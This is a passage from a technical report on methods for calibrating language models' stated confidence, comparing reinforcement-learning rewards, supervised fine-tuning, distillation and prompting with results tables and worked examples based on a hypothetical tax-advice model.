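A reward can also lead to lower accuracy even if, in theory, it gives a model no incentive to fail. Tan and colleagues designed one such reward to punish overconfidence more than underconfidence. Training with it resulted in 33% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53% when the reward was for correctness alone. Their proofs show how a model should behave to maximise its reward, but not what a limited amount of training will achieve.

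### Too few values to choose from

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from outputs it produces. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per maths question from each of three models and found that fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. If a model almost never states a confidence of 30%, training can rarely reward it for doing so.

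The mathematics makes this precise. Let π be the probability that the model writes a particular confidence value, u the expected reward for that value, and J the average reward over all the values it might write. The training step pushes the model towards the value with strength

π(u − J)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the tax model states 90% confidence in 98 of 100 attempts and 30% in the other two. Under the Brier penalty, the expected reward is −0.57 for stating 90% and −0.21 for stating 30%. The average reward J is therefore about −0.56, which is 0.35 below the reward for stating 30%, so the push towards 30% is 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.007. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.09, about 13 times as strong.

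After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's confidence still adjusted too little to difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues also show a training run in which ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. In their main results, however, AUROC on maths rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82 after RLCR, so the shortage of values seems to limit discrimination without preventing it from improving.

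Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 or 0). If 60% of the responses are correct, the correct ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average across all 50 responses is still 0.6. The method then selects equal numbers of responses for each target, so the model practises stating the full range of confidence levels. The model learns confidence from all the selected responses but reasoning only from the correct ones.

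Starting RLCR after the supervised round cut ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on maths and from 0.69 to 0.71 on other subjects, and accuracy rose slightly. The supervised round did much less on its own. On other subjects it cut the original model's ECE from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model had learned to express less confidence overall but had become worse at identifying its mistakes.

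### Accuracy against calibration

Ma and colleagues argue that using one reward for both accuracy and calibration puts the two goals in conflict. If a model is overconfident, the calibration penalty favours less confident responses. Confident responses are right more often, at least in a model with some discrimination, so moving probability away from them lowers accuracy. However, their proof is incomplete because they treat accuracy as fixed when working out which change would improve calibration. Raising accuracy also narrows the overconfidence gap, which can offset the conflict.

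Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and answer separately from the stated confidence. The reasoning and answer tokens earn a reward only for correctness. The confidence tokens earn more the closer the stated confidence is to a target, which combines the model's success rate over eight attempts with the correctness of the current answer. On five sets of maths problems, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better. On AIME 2024, for example, its AUROC was 0.914, compared with 0.823 for RLCR.

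The gains in accuracy and AUROC didn't reappear when Wang and colleagues ran both RLCR and DCPO. RLCR had slightly higher accuracy on maths (65.3% against 64.7%) and a higher AUROC (0.82 against 0.78), while DCPO had the lower ECE (0.122 against 0.145). RLCR's effect on accuracy also varies considerably between experiments, so a developer has to measure it for each model. Compared with the ordinary reward, RLCR lost less than one percentage point on the trained task in both experiments by Damani and colleagues and gained 1.2 points in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Lee and Lee found losses of 2.0 and 0.6 points for two Qwen models, but 7.4 points for the distilled Llama.

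DCPO's confidence reward is also flawed because it uses the absolute distance to the target, which Tan and colleagues note is not a proper scoring rule. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question and can't tell which of its answers are right, an even mixture gives a target of 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. Stating 80% confidence then gives an average distance of 0.20, while stating the correct 60% gives 0.24, so the reward favours overconfidence here.

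*RL-ARC* errs in the other direction, toward underconfidence. The model also states its confidence in its reasoning, and the method adds a penalty if this number differs from its confidence in a right answer or is high when the answer is wrong. If both penalties have the same weight as the original Brier penalty, a model with a 60% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating only 48% confidence in its answer. This underconfidence may partly explain why the method works on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident. For the three models that Lee and Lee tested, it reduced ECE on such questions from 0.20–0.28 under RLCR to 0.16–0.19, while AUROC rose for one model and stayed the same for the other two.

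### Supervised training with few labels

Reinforcement learning with these rewards needs graded answers throughout, which the tax company may not have. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) proposes EliCal, a two-stage method that needs far fewer. In the first stage, the model answers each of about 560,000 questions 20 times and learns to predict how often those answers will agree with its main answer. This doesn't require knowing the right answers. In the second stage, the model learns from a small set of graded questions to predict accuracy instead of agreement.

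EliCal freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices and a formula that computes a confidence score from the last layer. The score depends only on the question and is available before the model answers, so the company could use it to decide whether to run a search or call an adviser. But every answer to the same question gets the same score, and the model's written confidence doesn't change.

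The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B on five sets of questions like those in training and five others.

| Method | Graded questions | Similar questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between 20 samples | 0 | 0.736 | 0.702 |
| First stage only | 0 | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| Second stage only | 1,000 | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| Both stages | 1,000 | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| Both stages | about 560,000 | 0.865 | 0.858 |

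Ni and colleagues report that EliCal reaches about 98% of the best performance with 1,000 graded questions. Because chance alone gives an AUROC of 0.5, a fairer figure for the similar questions is 94% of the possible gain over chance. Even so, EliCal greatly reduces the number of graded questions needed. The first stage worked nearly as well with two samples per question as with 20.

These results fit the two-part view quite well. Training the model to report its own consistency gave it about the same discrimination as sampling, without the need to generate repeated answers. The large improvement came from training on outcomes, and 1,000 outcomes were enough once the first stage had prepared the model.

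*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) uses "calibration" in a different sense. Here it means that when a model is repeatedly asked for a random number from a stated distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean, its answers follow that distribution. Fine-tuning twelve models on such requests typically cut the error by a factor of two to four, including on kinds of distribution they hadn't seen. Changing the sampling temperature, or prompting the model to generate its own random seed, generally worked less well. The fine-tuning often made the models worse at arithmetic reasoning.

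A model that can simulate a coin landing heads 70% of the time can't necessarily estimate whether its tax advice has a 70% chance of being right, a distinction Baldelli and colleagues also draw. They show that fine-tuning can change a model's output probabilities in a general way, which is relevant to token-probability confidence, but they didn't test whether confidence in factual answers improved.

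### When the weights change again

Companies often fine-tune a model for reasons unrelated to calibration, such as teaching it the company's terminology. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines how such fine-tuning affects twelve confidence scores based on token probabilities or on agreement between outputs. It covers six models, from the small BART to Qwen2.5-14B, on translation, reading questions and school maths. It uses the prediction-rejection ratio, which in this report's terms measures discrimination. The ratio is 1 if discarding the least confident outputs first works as well as discarding the worst ones first, and 0 if it works no better than discarding at random.

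After fine-tuning, the ratio fell in 112 of 216 combinations of score, model and task, and rose in the other 104. About 40% of the changes were statistically significant. The nearly even split may partly come from how the paper counts them. Some scores are high when a model is sure and others when it is unsure, and their results are often similar in size but opposite in sign, such as 0.209 for token probability and −0.208 for token entropy in BART's translations. If the count doesn't reverse the sign for the second kind, the same change appears as both an improvement and a decline.

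The ratio also changed during training, falling by up to 0.29 from one epoch (a pass through the training data) to the next, and the best score after the first few epochs was not always the best later. *Confident in a Confidence Score* attributes part of this instability to confidence rising on outputs that resemble the training data, whatever their quality. Asked whether lightning ever strikes twice in the same place, one model gave a correct answer with a score of 0.39 before fine-tuning and a wrong answer with a score of 0.70 afterwards.

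This is a problem for post hoc recalibration, because a formula is fitted to the past accuracy of one version of a model. Suppose the company fitted temperature scaling to the original tax model, with the T of 5.4 that turns 90% into 60%. It then retrains the model with a calibration reward, and the new version is right 90% of the time when it writes 90%. If the old formula is still running, customers see 60% on those answers, which is 30 points too low.

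Grading a new batch of answers and refitting the formula fixes this kind of error. Refitting doesn't help if fine-tuning has changed the ranking, because Platt scaling keeps the answers in the new version's order. The company would then need a different source of confidence, such as a new probe or a second model trained on the new version's mistakes.

Calibration training faces a similar problem because the model changes as it learns. When Ma and colleagues calibrated their model on responses that its current version had not produced, ECE was 0.223 instead of 0.128 and accuracy was 56.3% instead of 60.8%. RLCR avoids this mismatch by training the answer and the confidence together. Its confidence estimates also carry over to new tasks better than those of a separate model trained afterwards. Damani and colleagues suggest this may be partly because RLCR has to keep adjusting the estimates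 as the model changes.

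## Distillation

Suppose the tax company wants a cheaper model and trains a small student on a large teacher's answers. The teacher is right 90% of the time and writes 90% after every answer, so it is calibrated. Every training example ends with the same number, so the number is the easiest part to learn. Tax law is much harder to learn, and the student is right only 50% of the time. It still writes 90%, so its overconfidence gap is 40 points. Its Brier score is 0.41, compared with 0.25 if it wrote 50%.

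The usual training objective does not prevent this. It makes the student's probabilities p_S match the teacher's p_T by minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over questions x and outputs y:

Σ p_T(y | x) log( p_T(y | x) / p_S(y | x) )

A student model that copied its teacher perfectly would give the same answers with the same confidence, so it would be just as well calibrated. In practice, students copy imperfectly, and *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that training a student to match its teacher transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration.

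The confidence that a teacher writes down is especially easy for a student to copy. Suppose the student can't tell two yes-or-no questions apart, and the teacher puts 90% on "yes" for one and 90% on "no" for the other. The student minimises the objective by putting 50% on each answer, which is the right confidence for a model that can't tell the questions apart. But the teacher wrote "90%" after both answers, so the student learns to write "90%" too.

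Distillation can also narrow the gap. If, before training, the small model was right 30% of the time and stated 90% confidence, distillation has narrowed its gap from 60 percentage points to 40.

### A teacher that sees the answer

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own response and the teacher assigns a probability to each token. In some recent versions, the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra text in its context, such as a worked solution or feedback from an automatic check. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that this setup trains a model to be overconfident, because the teacher's confidence rests on text that the student won't have.

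Let μ(x) be the student's chance of answering question x correctly, and μ_T(x, z) the teacher's chance when it also has the extra text z. Zhang and colleagues prove three results, each with its own assumption:

- If z contains information about correctness that x lacks, no function of x alone can always equal μ_T(x, z). The best estimate of it by squared error is μ(x), the student's own success rate.
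- If z contains information about the reasoning that x lacks, responses vary less on average given both x and z than given x alone.
- If z never lowers the average chance of success on any question, and raises it on some questions that actually occur, then μ_T(x, z) is on average higher than μ(x).

The third result is an upward bias in the student's confidence. If the tax model is right 50% of the time on its own and 95% of the time when given a worked solution, a student trained to match the teacher's success rate has a confidence target that is 45 points too high.

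This result follows almost directly from the assumption, because the average of a difference that is never negative and sometimes positive must be positive. It concerns the target, not what the student learns. For this to make the student overconfident, the teacher's written confidence has to follow μ_T and training has to move the student towards it, and neither is guaranteed. The teacher is scoring the student's response, so a teacher with the worked solution could in principle give a wrong answer low confidence. In these experiments, the extra text included a confidence score near 1.0, which the teacher may have copied.

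The proposed remedy, CaOPD, takes the confidence from the student's own results. The student answers each question K times, an automatic check grades the answers, and the success rate becomes the new confidence label:

μ̂(x) = (number of correct answers) / K

Software replaces the confidence score with this number in both the student's response and the teacher's extra text. Training then continues as before, so the student still learns its reasoning from the better-informed teacher. Eight answers per question were enough.

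The table compares CaOPD with SDFT, a form of on-policy distillation in which the extra text is an expert demonstration. Each cell gives accuracy, average confidence and ECE.

| Model and task | Before | SDFT | SDFT with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 31.0%, 89.7%, 0.587 | 49.1%, 97.2%, 0.486 | 50.0%, 38.2%, 0.266 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 64.7%, 97.1%, 0.324 | 67.6%, 99.6%, 0.321 | 70.6%, 69.9%, 0.228 |
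| Olmo-3-7B, science | 33.8%, 83.1%, 0.492 | 45.2%, 88.2%, 0.429 | 44.8%, 52.9%, 0.176 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | 54.4%, 91.1%, 0.367 | 67.6%, 98.1%, 0.304 | 72.1%, 89.1%, 0.177 |

Ordinary distillation narrowed the overconfidence gap in all four of Zhang and colleagues' tests, although they write that it widens the gap. A second method, SDPO, also narrowed it in all four tests. The students' confidence rose in all eight comparisons, as the theory predicts, but their accuracy rose more. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, confidence rose 7.5 points and accuracy rose 18.1.

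CaOPD lowered ECE in every row, but some large errors remained. On tool use, Qwen3-8B's gap shrank to −0.7 points while its ECE was still 0.228, so large errors in opposite directions were cancelling out. In three of the four rows, a model that wrote its overall accuracy after every answer would have had a better Brier score than CaOPD. For Qwen3-8B on science, that constant would score 0.25, while CaOPD scored 0.281. CaOPD did better when combined with SDPO, beating the constant in all four tests and cutting ECE from 0.298 to 0.133 in the best case. The main comparisons don't include a formula such as Platt scaling fitted to the distilled model's scores.

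It is also hard to tell how much discrimination improved. Zhang and colleagues measure it as the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer has strictly higher confidence, so a tie counts as zero. On tool use, Qwen3-8B scored 0.085 after SDFT and 0.555 with CaOPD. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it was at most 0.54 after SDFT and at least 0.555 with CaOPD. AUROC therefore improved, but the gain may have been as small as about 0.01.

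CaOPD has a clearer advantage in accuracy. On science questions, Qwen3-8B had almost the same ECE after training with the calibration reward RLCR (0.143) as with CaOPD and SDPO (0.141), but its accuracy was 65.8% with RLCR and 80.3% with CaOPD and SDPO. An ordinary correctness reward gave 74.5%, 8.7 points more than RLCR, which is a far larger gap than Damani and colleagues found. CaOPD's calibration carried over only partly to new questions. After training on tool use alone, the model's ECE on chemistry questions was 0.358 with CaOPD, compared with 0.599 with SDFT.

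### Where the label comes from

If a student copies whatever confidence it trains on, a developer can improve its calibration by changing the confidence numbers in its training data. Xi and colleagues tested this with the probes they had fitted to reasoning models. They sampled reasoning and answers to trivia questions, then replaced only the confidence numbers with the probes' estimates. In one example, Qwen3-14B said with 85% confidence that York, rather than Glasgow, was the first British city to be a European City of Culture. The probe estimated 66% confidence for that answer, so the training text became "York, 66".

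They then trained students on the same kind of material but took the number from different sources. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B on trivia and three other sets of factual questions.

| Source of the label | ECE, trivia | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training (original model) | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original model's stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
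| Agreement between samples | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Share of samples that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

All the students were about equally accurate, so the differences come from their confidence scores. The student in the second row also trained without extra weight on the confidence tokens, but this had little effect on the probe's student. Each student reproduced the pattern of the labels it was trained on, including their mistakes. Where the original model was most overconfident compared with the probe, the probe's student stayed within 16 points of the probe on average, while the student trained on the original numbers was 59 points away. On 13.4% of questions, agreement between samples was far below the probe's score and understated accuracy by 38 points. The student trained on agreement made the same error.

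The student trained on the share of samples that were right had twice the ECE on the other sets of the student trained on the probe's score, even though that share is a closer estimate of the model's accuracy on the training questions. Xi and colleagues suggest that the student can learn to reproduce the probe's score because it depends only on what the model's activations contain. The actual success rate also varies for reasons the activations don't reflect, and the student can only memorise that variation question by question. To test this, they trained a student on the actual success rates, reassigned to questions in the order of the probe's scores. ECE on the other sets fell from 0.228 to 0.145, while using the probe's values in the order of the success rates made no difference.

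The tax company wouldn't need distillation for trivia alone, since isotonic regression on the original model's scores reached an ECE of 0.013 there. But the same formula gave an ECE of 0.274 on the other sets, and it couldn't improve discrimination. The training also left firm misconceptions in place. When Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question however the options were ordered, every source of confidence stayed between 0.65 and 0.89.

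A probe can also be used to train a much smaller model. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion weights, as the teacher for two students with 86 million weights each. One, the ordinary student, learned from the teacher's output probabilities, and the other learned from the outputs of a probe on the teacher's activations. The students only pick an option, so confidence here is the probability of the chosen option, not a written number. The table shows results on AQuA-RAT, a set of five-option algebra problems.

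| System | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 44.7% | 74.5% | 30 points |
| Ordinary student | 26.6% | 48% | 21 points |
| Probe | 50.3% | 52% | 2 points |
| Student taught by the probe | 29.4% | 35.5% | 6 points |

The ordinary student inherited the teacher's overconfidence, but to a lesser degree. The average confidence of the student trained on the probe's labels was much closer to its accuracy. But guessing would get 20%, so neither student learned much algebra. The comparison also covers only average confidence and doesn't measure discrimination. The probe's labels were 22 points less confident than the teacher's, and applying temperature scaling to the teacher's probabilities before training a student might have produced much the same gap. Brown and Russell don't test this.

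Developers often keep only correct answers for distillation, which can remove every example of doubt. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) describes this problem in a preregistered experiment on Gemma 3 4B. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers determined the confidence label, from 5% to 95%. As planned, Cacioli then trained the model only on questions where its most common answer was correct. Nearly all of the remaining labels were high, so the trained model wrote high confidence almost every time, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

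Putting the other questions back raised AUROC to 0.774, although Cacioli treats this unplanned second run as exploratory. A control with shuffled labels stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the labels rather than practice with the format. The new model almost always gave its confidence as 5% or 95%. It was right 22.3% of the time when it gave 5% and 77.1% of the time when it gave 95%, so it was underconfident at 5% and overconfident at 95%. Its accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

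### Moving scaffolding into the weights

A developer can also distil the effect of a prompt. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines context distillation as a method in which teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher has the prompt. Training changes the student until it behaves without the prompt as the teacher does with it. Goldwaser and colleagues showed that a prompt is equivalent to a different patch to the weights for every token. A developer using context distillation tries to find one permanent change that has roughly the same effect as those patches across all tokens.

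Distillation comes close to an ideal comparison between prompts and training, because both are meant to produce the same behaviour. If the tax company's honesty instruction lowers the model's stated confidence from 90% to 60% on every answer, a perfectly distilled version will also state 60% on every answer, and it will be no better at finding its mistakes than the prompted model. Any difference in calibration would have to come from imperfect copying or from questions unlike those used in training.

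The method is older than most work on calibration training. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes distilling a 4,600-word prompt meant to make an assistant helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers ran a model with 52 billion weights on the prompt, stored the probabilities of its 50 most likely tokens at each position, and trained models of several sizes to match them. Human raters then compared the prompted and distilled models, which measured preference, not calibration. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) extended the idea to other kinds of context, including step-by-step reasoning. *When Context Returns* (2026) studies how putting a distilled prompt back into the context affects accuracy. This leaves open whether the tax company would lower its model's confidence twice by keeping an honesty instruction in the context after distilling it.

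The nearest test that measures calibration distils several prompts at once. Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, ran Mistral 7B with a set of differently worded prompts and took a weighted average of the probabilities. If three equally weighted prompts gave a label 95%, 70% and 60%, the student's target would be 75%. A student built on the same model learned to produce this average in a single run, making it 11 to 36 times faster. They report that their students' accuracy and uncertainty estimates were comparable to the teachers'. This suggests that distillation into the weights can preserve the calibration from a group of prompts, at least when the task is to sort short texts into fixed categories. Nobody seems to have run the same test with an honesty instruction and written confidence.

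Repeated sampling is another candidate for distillation, because it works well but takes a lot of compute. *Dist2ill* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-3B's ECE fell from 0.099 with ten reasoning samples to 0.036 with 100, and proposes distilling the information from many samples into a single run. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* uses confidence measured after an answer to train a predictor that runs before the model answers. Waiting for the answer takes about 2.3 to 2.5 times as much compute.

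### A model that changes during use

SECL is even harder to classify as scaffolding or training, because it updates the weights while the model is answering questions. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, start from the finding that a model's answer to "Is this answer correct?" is often better calibrated than the confidence it writes. SECL uses the model's answer to that question to correct its written confidence, and needs no graded answers.

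The original model gives the probability of "True" for its own answer and for several alternatives, and SECL converts these into a relative score. A model that called all five options equally true would get only 20% for its own answer, so agreeing with everything doesn't help. If this score c* is far enough from the written confidence c, training nudges the written number towards

target = c + 0.5 × (c* − c), with c* − c limited to between −0.15 and 0.15

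If the model writes 90% and its self-check gives 30%, the target is 82.5%. Training changes at most 0.02% of the weights, and the changes build up over many questions. To save time, SECL trains only when the model's output probabilities suggest that the type of question has changed.

Hedna and colleagues tested four small models on 2,000 questions in four blocks: school maths, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. They then repeated the test with the blocks in reverse order.

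| Model | ECE before | ECE with SECL | ECE, reverse order | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.510 → 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.189 | 0.684 → 0.643 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.558 → 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.173 | 0.600 → 0.521 |

The reported cut of 56 to 78% applies to the first question order. With the order reversed, the cut was 16 to 60%, so the benefit depends heavily on which questions arrive first. AUROC fell for three of the four models, so SECL mostly corrected the general level of confidence. The self-check was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was between 0.650 and 0.718, higher than SECL's for every model, and its Brier score was better for three of them. A company that can run the model about six times per question would usually do better to use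 the self-check directly.

The ordinary formulas also did well here. Hedna and colleagues found that temperature and Platt scaling reached a lower ECE than SECL when fitted to graded answers, though they squeezed the scores into a narrow range, such as 44% to 56% for one Llama model. SECL has the advantage of needing no graded answers. However, the researchers chose its settings from earlier runs and ablations, and picked four models whose self-checks were already better calibrated than their written confidence. SECL offered no benefit for Qwen2.5-3B, whose self-checks were not better calibrated.

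SECL also provides an example of inherited confidence. When Hedna and colleagues changed only the self-check, replacing it with agreement between ten samples, ECE rose to 0.432, much worse than the 0.170 before any training. A company using SECL would have no graded answers with which to detect this problem. The model's confidence also keeps changing during use, so an auditor would need saved copies of the weights to explain a confidence score that a customer saw last month.

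### Agents and the calibration-transfer gap

A confidence estimator that is reliable for a teacher agent can be overconfident when a student agent inherits it, because the student may make more mistakes. Suppose a tax return takes 20 steps, each of which succeeds or fails independently, and the teacher has a 99% chance of getting each step right while the student has a 97% chance. The teacher then completes about 82% of returns without a mistake, and the student about 54%. An estimator trained on the teacher's record would report 82% confidence at the start of each return, which is too high for the student.

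Lin and colleagues call this the calibration-transfer gap. They take an estimator that is perfectly calibrated on the teacher's work and measure its worst error on the student's:

gap = max over c of | P(success | estimate = c) − c |

One reason for the gap is that the student is less skilled. The other is that its mistakes lead to situations the teacher rarely encountered, such as a half-completed form with the wrong year on it, and these accumulate over a long task. On-policy distillation might help, because the student trains on situations it reaches itself. But Zhang and colleagues found that it can also raise confidence.

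The size of the gap in practice is largely untested. In a survey built around 120 papers, Lin and colleagues found none that measured whether estimates of success over a whole task stay calibrated when the student is the one acting. Zhang and colleagues come fairly close with their tool-use tests, but they elicit only one confidence score per response and leave confidence at each step to future work.

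## Scaffolding and training compared on the same models

Most studies of calibration test either scaffolding or training, and each uses its own models, questions and measures. If a prompt cuts ECE by 0.10 in one study and a training run cuts it by 0.30 in another, the gap may be due mainly to how overconfident the models were at the start. A fair comparison needs to test both changes on the same model and questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues come closest to this for ordinary instruction tuning. They measured how much tuning worsened the calibration of six open models, then how much of that damage a different prompt could repair.

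### The effect of instruction tuning

The six models were Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen3 (4B and 30B) and Gemma 3 (4B and 27B). Their developers have released both the base model and a version tuned as an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects. They tested the base model with a plain-text prompt, the tuned model with the same prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. The table gives averages over the six models.

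| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Tuned model, plain text | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Tuned model, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Tuning added 13.1 points of ECE, about five times the 2.7 points added by the template. The base and tuned models received identical text in the first two rows, so the 13.1 points come only from the change in weights. The template version also rewords the opening line slightly.

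The ratio varies a lot between models. Tuning added 32 points for Gemma 3 4B but only 2.2 for Llama 3.1 70B, where the template added 2.9. Without the two 4B models, the average ratio is about two to one.

These Brier scores probably cover only the chosen answers, although the paper describes them as covering the probabilities of all four options. With the template, Gemma 3 4B chose the right answer 58% of the time, so its score over all four options could not exceed 0.36, but the paper gives 0.42. A model with the same accuracy that put 100% on every answer it chose would score 0.42 on those answers.

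### Presenting the answer as the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked for confidence directly. They showed the model each of the four options in turn and asked how likely it was to be right. They took the model's confidence from the probability of the token "true", a percentage, or one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". In the ordinary version, the option appeared in the assistant's turn, as though the model had just given that answer. In the alternative, it appeared in the user's message. The table gives average ECE.

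| Reading | Base model | Tuned, answer as its own | Tuned, answer as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

Tuning and the template together raised ECE by 0.19, 0.22 and 0.16 on the three readings. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered it by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26. This reversed about half of the increase on the first reading and more than four-fifths on the second. On the third, it left the tuned models better calibrated than the base models. Changing the prompt can therefore reduce overconfidence even when training is its main cause.

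The ordinary prompt asks about "your answer" and the alternative asks about "the answer", so the wording may account for some of the effect that the paper attributes to ownership. The paper prints both prompts but not the one for the base models, so the comparison with those models is less secure than the comparison between the two framings. Also, three of the four answers shown to the model as its own were wrong, and it would not have chosen most of them.

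The effect of the repair also varied between models. With percentages, it lowered Qwen3 30B's ECE by 0.35, more than tuning and the template had added. It lowered Llama 3.1 70B's ECE by only 0.02, after an increase of 0.24.

The study did not measure AUROC, but its Brier scores allow a rough check on whether the prompt did more than lower confidence generally. Subtracting the same amount δ from every confidence score changes the Brier score by

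δ² − 2δ × (overconfidence gap)

If each model's confidence had fallen uniformly by its average drop, the average Brier score would have improved by about 0.08 for the probability of "true", 0.19 for percentages and 0.19 for phrases. The actual improvements were 0.09, 0.20 and 0.25. For the first two, subtracting a fixed amount from each model's confidence would have worked almost as well. Phrases improved more than a uniform drop would explain, mostly in the two Qwen models, which suggests that confidence shifted by different amounts on different items or that the models used the scale better.

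Because one option in four is right, assigning 25% to every option would also have done well, with an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.19. The tuned models' percentages scored 0.55 in the ordinary version and 0.35 in the alternative one. The study did not fit Platt scaling or any other recalibration formula.

The user framing also lowered average ECE on other tasks, by 0.08 to 0.14 on school maths, 0.06 to 0.08 on TruthfulQA, and 0.06 to 0.18 on MMLU questions without listed options, depending on how confidence was read. It lowered GPT-5.2's ECE on ordinary MMLU by 0.08 to 0.11. When confidence was read from phrases, GPT-5.2's average confidence fell by 0.22 but its ECE fell by only 0.11, so the drop probably made some of its ratings too low.

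### Different models under one prompt

Keeping the prompt fixed and changing the model also shows the influence of the weights. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did this with Humanity's Last Exam, using root-mean-square calibration error. This metric squares the gap in each bin before averaging, so large gaps count for more than in ECE.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
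|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20% | 55% | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 18% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3-mini | 13% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 8% | 93% | 83 | 45 |

The 49-point range is larger than the effect of almost any prompt in the literature. But o3's error was no lower than it would be if its confidence scores were replaced with random numbers from 0 to 100, as the last column shows. Han and colleagues found no clear relation between o3's confidence and its accuracy. Its scores were spread almost evenly over the scale, which lowers the error on a very hard exam even if the scores carry no information. So o3's weights gave it a much better general level of confidence than o1's on this exam, but not clearly better discrimination.

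The spread was still large in 2026. The next table gives results from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which uses one prompt for all models. The last column gives the approximate error a model with the same accuracy would have if it stated 100% confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error at constant 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
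| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did only slightly better than a model that was always certain. Accuracy explains some but not all of the differences in the table. Five models on the leaderboard had accuracies between 44% and 47%. Scale Labs gives calibration errors for four of them: 20, 38, 51 and 51.

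Michael and colleagues found a similar spread on LifeEval, the test about ages of death. Ten of their eleven models had nearly the same average chance of being right, between 53.0% and 54.5%. Their ECE ranged from 0.025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.267 for Claude Haiku 3, which stated an average confidence of 80%. Differences in accuracy can't explain that range, though some models may have memorized the life tables.

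These comparisons show how much calibration can vary between sets of weights, but they don't isolate the effect of any one training method, because the models also differ in size, training data and many other ways. A fixed prompt can also suit some models better than others. When Han and colleagues added a request to explain the confidence score, o3's calibration error on easy school maths fell from 24 to 9, while the errors of the other three models stayed the same. o3 had been underconfident on these problems, and the new prompt removed its lowest scores, even though o3 didn't write the explanation. On the hard exam, where o3 was overconfident, the same change could make calibration worse.

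### A strong prompt against calibration training

Papers on calibration training usually compare the trained model with the original model given an ordinary prompt for a confidence score. A better prompt would be a stronger baseline. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, tested one on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, alongside RLCR, the reinforcement learning method with a Brier penalty.

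Their prompt tells the model to list the possible answers with probabilities that add up to 1. If the question has no fixed options, the list must include "None of the above" to cover answers the model didn't list. The answer with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. On one multiple-choice question about advertising rules, the model gave its choice 98% under the ordinary prompt but 60% under the new one, with the rest divided among the other options.

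Each cell in the table gives ECE, then AUROC. Wang, Ma and Liu trained on MedQA for the three multiple-choice sets. For the two open-ended sets, they trained on HotpotQA without its paragraphs.

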